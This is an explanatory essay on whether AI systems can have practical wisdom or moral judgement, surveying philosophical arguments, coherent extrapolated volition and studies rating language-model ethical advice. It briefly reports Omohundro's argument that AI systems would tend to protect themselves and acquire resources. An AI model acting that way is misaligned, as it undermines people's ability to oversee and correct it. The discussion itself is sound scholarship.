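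### Acting for the right reasons

Critics of machine wisdom can also appeal to Aristotle's view that a wise person does what is right for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives children the correct change only because of the camera above the till does the right thing, but we don't admire him for it.

1. A wise agent acts for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to value something.
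3. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
4. Machines feel nothing.
5. So machines cannot be wise.

Véliz supports the third premise with a thought experiment about a moral zombie. In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity, keeps promises and apologises, but feels no sympathy or guilt. Suppose it is standing on a woman's foot and she asks it to stop because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, and Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. Véliz thinks a machine's "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

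Semler replies that people can desire things without feeling anything in particular. A lecturer who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may have no feeling of wanting it. Her desire consists in what it does, which is to combine with her beliefs and lead her to pick up the marker. If a machine could desire, in this sense, to do what is right, and believed that helping a stranger was right, it could help the stranger for a moral reason.

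She also argues that responding to moral reasons requires an agent to notice the morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and decide differently when those facts are different. An adviser who recommends that the tenant pay €2,000 should therefore recommend less on learning that the landlord turned away a willing replacement in the first week, but should not change the figure on learning that the tenant has red hair. This condition is demanding if it has to hold across a wide range of facts, but it does not require feeling.

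Semler defends only the possibility of such a machine. In her January 2025 Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, she argues that the language models and other learning systems of the time had no mental states, and so could not act intentionally, let alone for moral reasons. AI systems have changed a lot since then. Whether they now have beliefs and desires depends partly on what they can do and partly on which theory of belief is correct, which philosophers have not agreed on.

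Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in a 2015 discussion of autonomous weapons that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, so nobody can program a machine to exercise moral judgement. The philosophers Jason Swartwood and Valerie Tiberius describe a similar view among virtue ethicists, in a passage that Spence (2023) quotes against Tsai in *Smart Machines and Wise Guys*. On this view, if no set of principles captures what a wise person understands, a person has to acquire that understanding through experience and reflection.

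Semler answers that this is a problem with a particular way of programming machines. That answer is stronger now than when programmers wrote most AI systems as explicit rules. A language model learns from examples, as children partly do, rather than from a complete list of moral principles, and nobody can read its principles off its code. This doesn't show that it has learned the right things, but it does mean that the lack of such a list is no obstacle to practical wisdom.

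Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other argument is about motives. A racist might join the army because he wants to kill people of a certain race, but fight in a just war and shoot only lawful targets. Most of us would still object to sending him. They think we should also be uneasy about a soldier who obeys the laws of war but cannot care about them, and that an autonomous weapon resembles this second soldier.

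The second soldier is a better comparison, because a machine can lack good reasons without having hateful ones. A tenant who discovers that the judge despises her has a complaint even if the verdict was correct, but it is less clear that she has one if the judge felt nothing about her. The three philosophers also accept that their objection can be outweighed, for instance if autonomous weapons made significantly fewer moral mistakes than human soldiers. So even if the argument succeeds, it gives us a reason against using such machines without establishing how strong that reason is.

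### Caring what is at stake

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel. Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, defines judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. His argument goes roughly like this:

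1. Judgement requires caring about what one's conclusions are about.
2. Nothing matters to a computer.
3. So a computer can reckon but cannot judge.

According to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Philosophy Now's review of his 2019 book, Smith says that computers don't "give a damn", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland. The reviewer explains this as meaning that computers have no "skin in the game".

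That explanation can't be quite right for judges. Courts disqualify a judge who has a financial interest in the result, because a personal stake makes judgement worse. Smith himself calls judgement dispassionate. We want a judge to be committed to getting the case right, and a judge can be committed without gaining or losing anything.

The best reply to the second premise is that commitment shows in conduct. A committed judge rereads the lease when the dates do not add up, asks for the missing letter, and changes a draft she was pleased with when she finds a mistake in it. A machine could do all this, and if it did so reliably, even when nobody was checking, we would need some reason to say that it was not committed to getting the case right. Smith would presumably answer that it was only reckoning about when to reread. That answer assumes that commitment involves something more than reckoning,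 and if that is a feeling, the earlier arguments apply.

The political theorist Sonali Chakravarti applies Smith's distinction to juries. Chakravarti thinks that an AI system deals with the quantity of uncertainty, while jurors have to attend to its quality by asking whether their doubt means that they should keep deliberating or that the evidence is too weak to convict. This is a good description of what jurors should do, but it is less clear that machines can't do it. A machine can distinguish between "I am 70 per cent sure, and the landlord's emails would settle it" and "I am 70 per cent sure, and nothing else could help".

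Chakravarti's other point is harder to answer in this way. She says that the gravity of possibly hurting an innocent person is an essential part of judging someone guilty. A machine could take the risk of a wrongful conviction fully into account without finding it grave. If she is right, the machine's verdict would lack something even if it were correct.

### Two advisers with the same record

Each of these arguments is that a machine lacks some inner state. According to the functional view of wisdom, that lack may be a reason not to praise the machine, but it is no reason to ignore its advice if the advice is reliably what a wise person would give. This view fits well with accounts that treat wisdom as a skill. Swartwood's *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* compares wisdom to the decision-making of expert firefighters. Their skill is useful to people in a burning house because it helps them get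 out, whatever the firefighters feel.

The difficulty is in the word "reliably". Suppose two mediators, Marta and Viktor, have spent ten years settling lease disputes in the same town. Marta cares about the people who come to her. Viktor doesn't, but he gets paid when both sides sign and nobody complains. In those ten years, every settlement that both sides were happy to sign has been a good one, so Marta and Viktor have always given the same advice.

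Then a landlord offers to cancel a tenant's debt if the tenant leaves by Friday, and the tenant is delighted. According to one of the letters, the tenant's brother, who has a learning disability, sleeps in the spare room. He is not a party to the dispute, and nobody has told him about it. None of the earlier disputes involved anyone like him. Marta asks where he will live. Viktor has no reason to ask, and both sides sign.

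Their record could not have revealed this difference. If two advisers have agreed in 1,000 disputes, and future disputes are drawn from the same mix, we can be about 95 per cent confident that they will disagree in fewer than 3 in 1,000. If they disagreed at a rate of 3 in 1,000, the chance of their agreeing 1,000 times in a row would be only about 5 per cent (0.997^1,000). But this calculation doesn't apply to kinds of dispute that were not in the mix.

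Véliz makes a similar point about machines. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. This rule fails when the machine has to vaccinate a child, who may cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine is still trying to avoid causing crying rather than suffering, and it will eventually meet a case that nobody wrote an exception for.

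The example of Viktor and Marta supports the claim that an adviser needs the right aims, but only weakly supports the claim that it needs emotions. Viktor failed because he was aiming at signatures. If he had felt nothing but had aimed at settlements that were good for everyone they affected, he would have had a reason to look for people like the brother. Marta's feelings probably helped her notice the brother, but they might also have made her so sorry for him that she forgot what the landlord was owed. Semler observes that fear, frustration and self-interest often lead human moral judgement astray.

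A true moral zombie would agree with a caring person in every possible case, including unforeseen ones. Véliz doubts that anyone will build such a machine. The functional view seems right about what would make a machine's advice worth having. But nobody can observe what a machine would do in every case, so we have to predict it from what we know, including how the machine arrives at its advice. Its inner workings therefore matter when we decide whether to rely on it, as well as whether it deserves praise.

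Véliz also objects that treating machines as moral agents would let the people who build and deploy them escape blame. That is a real danger, but it doesn't count against taking a machine's advice. A court can use the software and still hold its makers and the judge responsible.

Semler's thesis challenges the functional view more directly. She argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to existing AI systems, even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because this replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. On her view, some events ought to be things that somebody does. For example, a court that sends a man to prison also condemns what he did, and if a machine that is not an agent produces the sentence, it isn't obvious that anyone has condemned it. This objection applies much more strongly to a machine that decides than to one that advises a judge who then makes up her own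 mind.

The objection might also no longer apply to a future machine that was a moral agent. Semler says that people who oppose robot judges would then have to explain why consciousness matters for sentencing in particular, rather than just reply that the machine isn't conscious. She allows that there may be such an explanation, and Chakravarti's point about gravity could be the start of one.

### Why greater intelligence does not bring good aims

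The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If this is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is good and start to pursue it.

Intelligence, in the sense of working out what will happen and finding effective means, can serve good or bad aims. Suppose a program predicts how much rent each tenant would agree to pay. A mediator can use it to find a figure that both sides can accept, and a landlord can use it to get as much as possible out of frightened people. More accurate predictions would help them both, but wouldn't change the landlord's aim. Aristotle made much the same distinction when he separated cleverness from practical wisdom.

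Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence from human beings. Some of them have a higher IQ than most people, and they can report what others think is right and wrong, but they feel no remorse. But Semler points out that psychopaths also have many problems governing their own behaviour rationally, so they may not be examples of excellent reasoning with bad aims.

A philosopher could reject the thesis by arguing that moral truths move anyone who understands them. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never motivate us to act. Followers of Immanuel Kant think that reason alone can lead us to do what is right. If they are correct, a fully rational machine would have good aims. But being rational in their sense includes recognising moral demands, and a machine could presumably excel at engineering or persuasion without doing that.

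Intelligence may come with some aims, though not the ones we hoped for. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps them achieve their goals. Véliz objects to calling these tendencies "drives", since the machine need not feel any pull. Her objection seems right, but a machine could still acquire resources without feeling any pull to do so.

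The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and it doesn't imply that intelligent machines will usually have bad aims. Developers can try to train good aims into a system, and a more intelligent system may better understand what they want. It may also pursue good aims more effectively, since even a well-meaning mediator will do some damage if they can't follow the accounts. But developers have to work on the system's aims as well as its intelligence. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a generally intelligent and good machine would have to make its own moral judgements, which raises problems that researchers have barely begun to study.

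### Wise systems, wise advice and wiser people

A wise system would itself have whatever wisdom requires. Something can be a source of wise advice without being wise, such as a book of proverbs. A tool can also make people wiser without giving them any advice. For example, a program might prompt a landlord and a tenant to each write down the other's best argument before they negotiate, without suggesting a figure.

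In practice, a system can have one of these without the other. A system that gave excellent advice without explaining it would leave its users in the niece's position. The program that asks for the other side's best argument might work well even if it understood nothing about leases.

Tools can also shape a decision without recommending anything. Spence discusses the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's example of ultrasound scans, which give parents information about the health of a foetus and so change the moral choices they face. Verbeek concludes that people and technology share in moral agency. Spence asks whether they might share in wisdom in a similar way while people stay fully in control. That seems possible, though leading parents to a wiser decision would not make the scan itself wise.

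Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, thinks that the last of these roles, supporting people's moral and intellectual improvement, is the only acceptable use of AI. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she understands wisdom as moral or intellectual expertise together with a habit of regulating oneself responsibly in light of one's values as a whole. She warns that machine expertise, or the appearance of it, will be an increasingly convenient substitute for human expertise, and that people may lose the work through which they develop wisdom.

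Her concern about practice is serious, but her conclusion is too strong. A passenger who wants compensation for a cancelled flight needs the correct amount, and it would be odd to withhold a reliable calculation because it won't improve his character. The concern has more force for judges, who have to exercise judgement to become good at it. A court could ask its judges to write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before they see the machine's recommendation. This would take longer than approving a draft, but the judges would still get practice and could compare their own decisions with the machine's.

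## What would make one moral judgement better than another

Swartwood's readers agree with him about slavery, so he could call it badly wrong for Huckleberry Finn to turn in Jim, who had escaped from it. Huck's neighbours would have called it right. If people can only compare a machine's moral judgement with their own opinions, the best possible machine would agree with them about everything, and no machine could be wiser than they are. To say that a machine is wiser than us, we need a standard by which our present opinions could be mistaken.

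Some of our present moral beliefs are probably wrong. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine that the Greek mathematician Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. They ask what strategy we would want Archimedes to have followed if we couldn't tell him what he was getting wrong. They think that, relative to the future, we are in much the same position as Archimedes.

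### A system trained in 1800

In a more recent version of the case, suppose that merchants in Charleston, South Carolina, build a language model in 1800 and train it on the newspapers, sermons, law reports and letters of respectable people. Nearly all of this text treats slavery as normal, though a few Quaker pamphlets condemn it. A planter asks the system whether it is wrong to own people.

It would most likely tell him that it isn't. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", a small model produced the stock Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A model about three times as large wrote what looked like demographic analysis, with invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Its prose was more respectable but no less prejudiced. This is a single sample from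 a prompt that named the topic, however, and a neutral opening led to a birth notice instead.

### What a machine's disagreement could mean

Suppose the Charleston system nevertheless answers that slavery is wrong. What it has achieved depends on what moral judgements are, a question in metaethics.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, just as the distance to the moon doesn't depend on what astronomers think. If they are right, the system may have found a truth that nearly everyone in Charleston had missed. The planter still has some reason for doubt, since a machine that contradicts everybody is more often faulty than right. If realism is true, a machine could be morally wiser than all of us, but we would need something other than realism to recognise it.

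Constructivists think that moral truths depend on a process of reasoning, such as working out which principles people would accept under fair conditions. Ideal-observer theories say that what is right is what a fully informed and impartial person would approve of. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's views, gives a related account, in which someone who asks what is right is asking what they would want if they were fully informed, had weighed every argument, and understood and controlled themselves perfectly. On these views, the system may have predicted what the planter would accept on reflection.

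The prediction could be false, because a planter who knew everything might still want to own people. Arbital's account allows that people may not all be asking the same moral question, so this planter and the people he owns might mean different things by "right". An ideal-observer theory can avoid this result by requiring the observer to be impartial, but impartiality is itself a moral ideal, and the planter can ask why it should count.

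Relativists think moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or society. On this view, the system's answer is false by the standards of respectable Charleston and true by ours. Expressivists think moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing facts. For them, the system may differ from its owners only in attitude, if it has attitudes at all.

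Relativism and expressivism both allow people to condemn slavery. An expressivist who hates slavery can sincerely call the system's answer better, because calling it better also expresses an attitude. Relativists and expressivists can both object that the planter relies on false beliefs about the people he owns. They have more difficulty explaining how a machine could be wiser than everyone when people agree on the facts but care about different things.

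### How the system could improve on its teachers

Arbital lists three ways someone's moral views can improve: learning more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding themselves better. The Charleston system could do some of each using only the text it already has.

Planters often said that enslaved people were content and could not manage on their own. Newspapers that printed these claims also printed advertisements offering rewards for people who had run away, and some described the fugitive as a skilled carpenter or as able to read. An AI system that connected the claims with the advertisements could discover that the planters it had learned from were wrong about the facts.

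It could also find that many of them believed in a natural right to liberty. That belief conflicts with slavery, but a person could become consistent by giving up either one. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh defended slavery and rejected the claim that all men are created equal. Finally, the system might find that arguments for slavery seemed most convincing to people who made money from it.

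Ordinary training may discourage all of this. A model trained to predict text learns what people usually say, and people in Charleston didn't usually draw these conclusions. Developers then often train the model not to cause offence. *Token and Taboo* raises the worry that training a model to be "harmless" by current norms may interfere with its ability to question moral taboos. Its example is America in 1850, where it was taboo to say that nothing was wrong with interracial relationships. A Charleston company that wanted to keep its customers would have trained its model not to give the answer about slavery.

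### Telling progress from error

If the system tells the planter that slavery is wrong and so is compulsory schooling, he may well take both answers for malfunctions. We think the first is obviously correct and the second probably isn't, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that people may someday regard compulsory schooling as child abuse, or may instead come to think it abusive to let children leave school at 18. They ask how a machine with no more moral expertise than Archimedes could recognise some of our ethics as progress and not just as change. Changing its values at random wouldn't help, since most random changes would be foolish.

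Our sense that morality has improved is weak evidence that it has, since a Spartan would have thought the same about the morality of Sparta. Schwitzgebel (2025) points out in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* that anyone who accepts the main moral views of their time will tend to think them closer to the truth than earlier ones.

People also tend to believe that earlier generations behaved better. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to an AI model and predict its moral judgements. Some used Talkie, a model trained only on pre-1930 text, and the others used a modern model. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to see the past as more moral than the present. This shows that people's impressions of moral history are easy to shift, which is another reason not to rely on them.

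Schwitzgebel suggests testing whether changes in values have any direction. One could score each society from −1 to +1 on a value such as racial equality. If values drift at random, societies should not tend to move towards any particular score. If history tends towards moral truth, and the correct score is +0.8, societies should move towards +0.8 and tend to stay there.

A simple equation covers both theories:

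next score = present score + *k* × (0.8 − present score) + random change

If *k* is zero, the score drifts at random. If *k* is 0.1 per generation and a society starts at −0.6, its expected score after ten generations is 0.8 − 1.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about +0.3. With enough history, researchers could in principle estimate *k*. But societies can move towards a value that isn't correct, just as diets in many countries have moved towards more sugar, which doesn't show that sugar is good for us.

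*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an AI system can anticipate moral change. Qiu and colleagues adapted language models to text from each of nine centuries and summarised each model's values as 19 numbers. In one test, a system learns from successive centuries and scores higher the closer its values are to those of later ones. The score measures how well the system anticipates change, but it measures progress only if later values are better. If the defenders of slavery had won and written the books of the next two centuries, the same test would give higher scores to systems that approved of slavery. Qiu and colleagues also started from models already trained on modern text, so even their medieval model may contain information about what came later.

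Arbital proposes looking at why people would change their views, and counting changes that come from new facts, more arguments or better self-understanding. It rejects just asking a machine what people will believe in a thousand years, because the machine would influence the answer and people might by then have damaged their own minds while trying to improve them.

People in Charleston could have applied part of this test by teaching some enslaved children to read and seeing whether the children learned. They could also have checked the system's claims about schools. If its case against schools failed and its case against slavery held up, they would have had a reason to treat the two answers differently. But the planter could not have learned from any such check how much a stranger's suffering should matter compared with his own fortune.

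### Aiming a system at idealised values

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions, rather than on what they want now. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

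Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would want if they changed in certain ways, such as by knowing more. Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had developed further together, and were more like the people we wish we were. The last condition matters when people have desires they reject. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

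Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would want.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes. It isn't a majority vote, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and to stop or call a programmer rather than guess if the extrapolation became too chaotic. He soon came to think that some of these rules might not belong in the initial design, because they could make it too hard for people to replace that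 design with something better.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the proposal as an example of *indirect normativity*, which means giving a machine a way of finding out what to value. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) distinguishes this from direct specification, in which the designers list the values themselves. The indirect method is attractive because the Charleston merchants would have included slavery in any such list.

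Bostrom also considers telling the machine to do whatever is morally right. This instruction suits moral realism, but it may give the machine no goal if there are no moral truths. Arbital objects that designers have to give a machine a question it can compute, and that the word "right" doesn't provide one.

Bostrom supports the indirect approach with a principle of *epistemic deference*. A superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, would be more likely than we are to have true beliefs, so we should defer to its opinion wherever feasible. Applied to moral questions, this assumes that moral judgements can be right or wrong and that greater intelligence helps a system tell which are right. A system could be superhuman at predicting cotton prices and still repeat the defences of slavery preached in Charleston. It is a separate question whether people should defer to a system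 whose values they cannot verify.

### Why the starting point matters

About half the people in Charleston in 1800 were enslaved. Their wish not to be owned was strong and clear, and finding it required little extrapolation. If the merchants had included everybody, the result would probably have been a judgement against slavery. But they would first have had to decide that enslaved people's wishes counted, and if they had believed that, they might have rejected slavery without the machine.

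Yudkowsky wanted to include all of humanity and give the programmers no extra say. But he admits that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems: deciding what a system should aim at, finding out what people want, and dealing with changes in the target. Extrapolation mainly addresses the last two. A system that predicted exactly what every planter would want on reflection would still be aiming at what planters want.

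The rule for combining people's wishes is also a moral choice. One way is to imagine them bargaining, with one person chosen at random to decide everything if they fail to agree. Arbital reports an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that for everyone else the best outcome is worth 1, an empty future 0 and this hell −100. Their expected value from failing to agree is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would do better to accept an empty future, so the 1 per cent could demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use the rule.

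People's extrapolated wishes may also fail to agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. Arbital proposes that where wishes diverge, as they might about pizza toppings, the system should leave people alone. That is sensible for matters of taste, but if the planters and the people they owned still disagreed after extrapolation, leaving everyone alone would keep those people enslaved. Yudkowsky's preference for preventing harm may help, but somebody has to decide whether ending slavery counts as preventing a harm or as imposing a new way of life.

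Some critics reject the whole approach. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that it treats deep disagreements about values as errors and puts a hypothetical, idealised state above what people actually say they want. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to think of humanity as having a hidden goal that AI should help discover. These objections are strong when a government tells citizens what they "really" want, but weaker in the Charleston case, because the planters were making an error and respecting expressed views would mostly have protected the people whose views were published.

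The alternatives also have trouble with the case of 1800. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes collecting the values people state into an explicit target that others can inspect. Inspectors could see who had been left out, but the result would still depend on whom the merchants asked. *Position* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any goal requires these and people can check some of them today. Accuracy would have helped correct the planters' beliefs about the people they owned. But a competent, honest and law-abiding machine in Charleston would also have helped return fugitives to their owners under a federal law passed in 1793.

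### Training without an answer key

Developers can train a system to prove theorems by letting it attempt thousands of proofs, checking every step with a program, and reinforcing whatever led to the valid ones. No program can check moral judgements this way, so people have to check them, and their own opinions may need correcting.

Suppose 1,000 moral questions have right answers, and all the graders make the same mistake on 100 of them. A system that always agrees with the graders scores 1,000 but is right about only 900 questions, while a system that is always right scores 900. Training will therefore favour the worse system. If the graders' mistakes were independent, developers could correct most of them by asking more graders. But respectable people in Charleston shared the same mistake, so asking more of them would not have corrected it.

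For its 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, AI Impacts described wisdom as thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. Such errors may take generations to become apparent, which is far too slow for training an AI. In 1800, for example, slavery had made Charleston rich, and a merchant there would probably have judged the decision to rely on it a success.

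*Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning entry by Ruthenis, argues that the main obstacle to automating philosophy or wisdom is the lack of definitions precise enough to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Ruthenis proposes that philosophical reasoning is largely the search for good sets of concepts, which describe a subject compactly and work in new cases as well as familiar ones. A bad set needs constant repairs. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Some metals gained weight when they burned, so defenders of the theory had to give phlogiston negative weight in those cases.

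Defences of slavery needed ad hoc claims to explain away contrary evidence. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright invented a disease, drapetomania, to explain why enslaved people who were supposedly contented ran away. A grader could mark down an argument for relying on such claims without first deciding whether slavery was wrong. Developers could train AI on these grades, but they won't catch every bad view, since "the strong may do as they like" is simple and needs no ad hoc claims.

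Developers could also use history to test training methods. They could look for one that leads a model trained on text available in 1800 to reject slavery without being told the answer, and then use the same method on a current model. Developers would still be judging the method by our opinions, but only on questions where we have unusually good reasons to be confident.

The main difficulty is that history offers few reversals as clear as this one. Suppose developers test methods on ten of them, each with a yes-or-no answer. A method that answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If the developers try 1,000 such methods, the chance that at least one does so is about 62 per cent.

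## What tests of AI judgement measure

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers testing an AI system's judgement have to measure something related to it. They may check whether its verdicts match people's, ask people whose advice they prefer, or grade the reasons it gives. Some leave morality aside and test judgement on questions that events later settle, such as who will win an election. A system can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

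### Matching people's verdicts

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two of them compare the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgements of experts or people hired online.

An AI's predictions of moral ratings can rise and fall with people's actual ratings and still differ greatly from them. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard's team had two ChatGPT models predict how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the average ratings of 940 people but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations. Similarly, the readings of a thermometer that is always three degrees too high correlate perfectly with the temperature but are always wrong.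 The newer of the two models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

Even a perfect match with people's answers would not be evidence of good judgement. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system which perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger.

### Whose answers people prefer

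In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A moral Turing test applies this standard to answers to moral questions. A machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so in a comparative version the judges say which answer is better.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both versions with GPT-4, a 2023 model. They took ten short scenarios, including a robbery at gunpoint and a man wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. They then paired the best student answer to each scenario with GPT-4's first answer. Participants compared the answers on ten qualities without knowing that a computer had written some of them. The abstract describes the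 participants as a representative sample of 299 US adults, and the analysis covers 286 of them.

Participants preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of the ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. The answers didn't reliably differ in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed. The overall effect size was large (*r* = 0.64), but it mostly reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4, and the typical preference was small. On a scale from −10 (preferring the student in all ten pairs) to 10 (preferring the computer in all ten), the median score was 1.4. A participant who always expressed a preference would get that score, on average, by choosing the computer 5.7 times and the student 4.3 times.

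When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified that answer more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original version of the test, though it passed the comparative one. But almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to rob a stranger at gunpoint, so scenarios like this one mainly tested how well GPT-4 could explain an uncontroversial verdict.

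*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the study used 50 dilemmas and 900 raters, and found no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed.

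In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating such ratings as more reliable than Appiah's own judgement. Someone who quickly reads a letter and two replies may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) partly addresses this objection by including raters who knew more about ethics. The study compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethical decisions. Those who scored one reply at a time found the two sources about equally useful. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.08),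 well within the margin of error.

Raters who saw both replies chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 60 per cent for people recruited online, 56 per cent for the experts and 51 per cent for the business students. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result is compatible with a clear expert preference for either source. In the main study, about 54 per cent of a further 212 people preferred GPT-4's advice when they didn't know who had written it. These results broadly support Dillion's. They appeared in 2026 but concern a model from 2023.

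### How much of the preference is style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, objects that Aharoni and colleagues' participants may have been responding to the way GPT-4 writes. GPT-4's answers were about 25 per cent longer than the students', at 405 characters against 324. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person and robbed someone hard-working to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote about the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and a cycle of addiction. It isn't obvious whether GPT-4's answer contains better reasons or only grander words.

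Making the two sources sound alike is one way to separate style from substance. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, and raters still found its advice about as useful as his. Style therefore seems unlikely to explain why GPT-4 did as well as the columnist, although sounding like him may also make its advice seem more authoritative.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of two old models from the GPT-3.5 family. On dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, participants agreed with the models' answers more than with people's. This preference disappeared when the researchers had another model shorten the models' answers and add typos to make them sound more like ordinary people's.

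That seems to be good evidence for the style objection, but length and typos did not predict which answers people agreed with. The researchers also rewrote only the older model's answers, for which the preference had not been statistically significant to begin with. Shortening an answer can remove reasons as well as padding.

Style probably explains some of GPT-4's advantage over the students, but the experiments don't show how much. Christian Terwiesch, one of Meincke's co-authors, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good. Matching style perfectly wouldn't solve this problem, because a bad argument can be persuasive in plain language too.

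High ratings are evidence that a system can produce advice that sensible people find helpful when they read it, which many people would have doubted a few years earlier. But the raters in these studies did not have to live with the consequences of the advice, and none of the studies followed up with the people who had written to the column.

### Noticing what matters

By the time a dilemma appears in an advice column, somebody has already decided which facts to include. Snoswell and colleagues think that testing a model on neatly packaged cases does 99 per cent of the work for it. In the lease dispute between Marta and Viktor's clients, the hard part was noticing one sentence about a brother in the spare room. A researcher who asked "Should the mediator consider the tenant's disabled brother?" would have already pointed out that detail to the model.

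Kilov and colleagues compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with members of the public on five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and identifying missing information. The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. For the second, the researchers used 12 new cases, removing morally loaded words and leaving in irrelevant details. Nearly 600 people in each experiment compared pairs of answers.

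The researchers converted these choices into a score, β, for each model on each task, with the public's answers set at zero. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the public's is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

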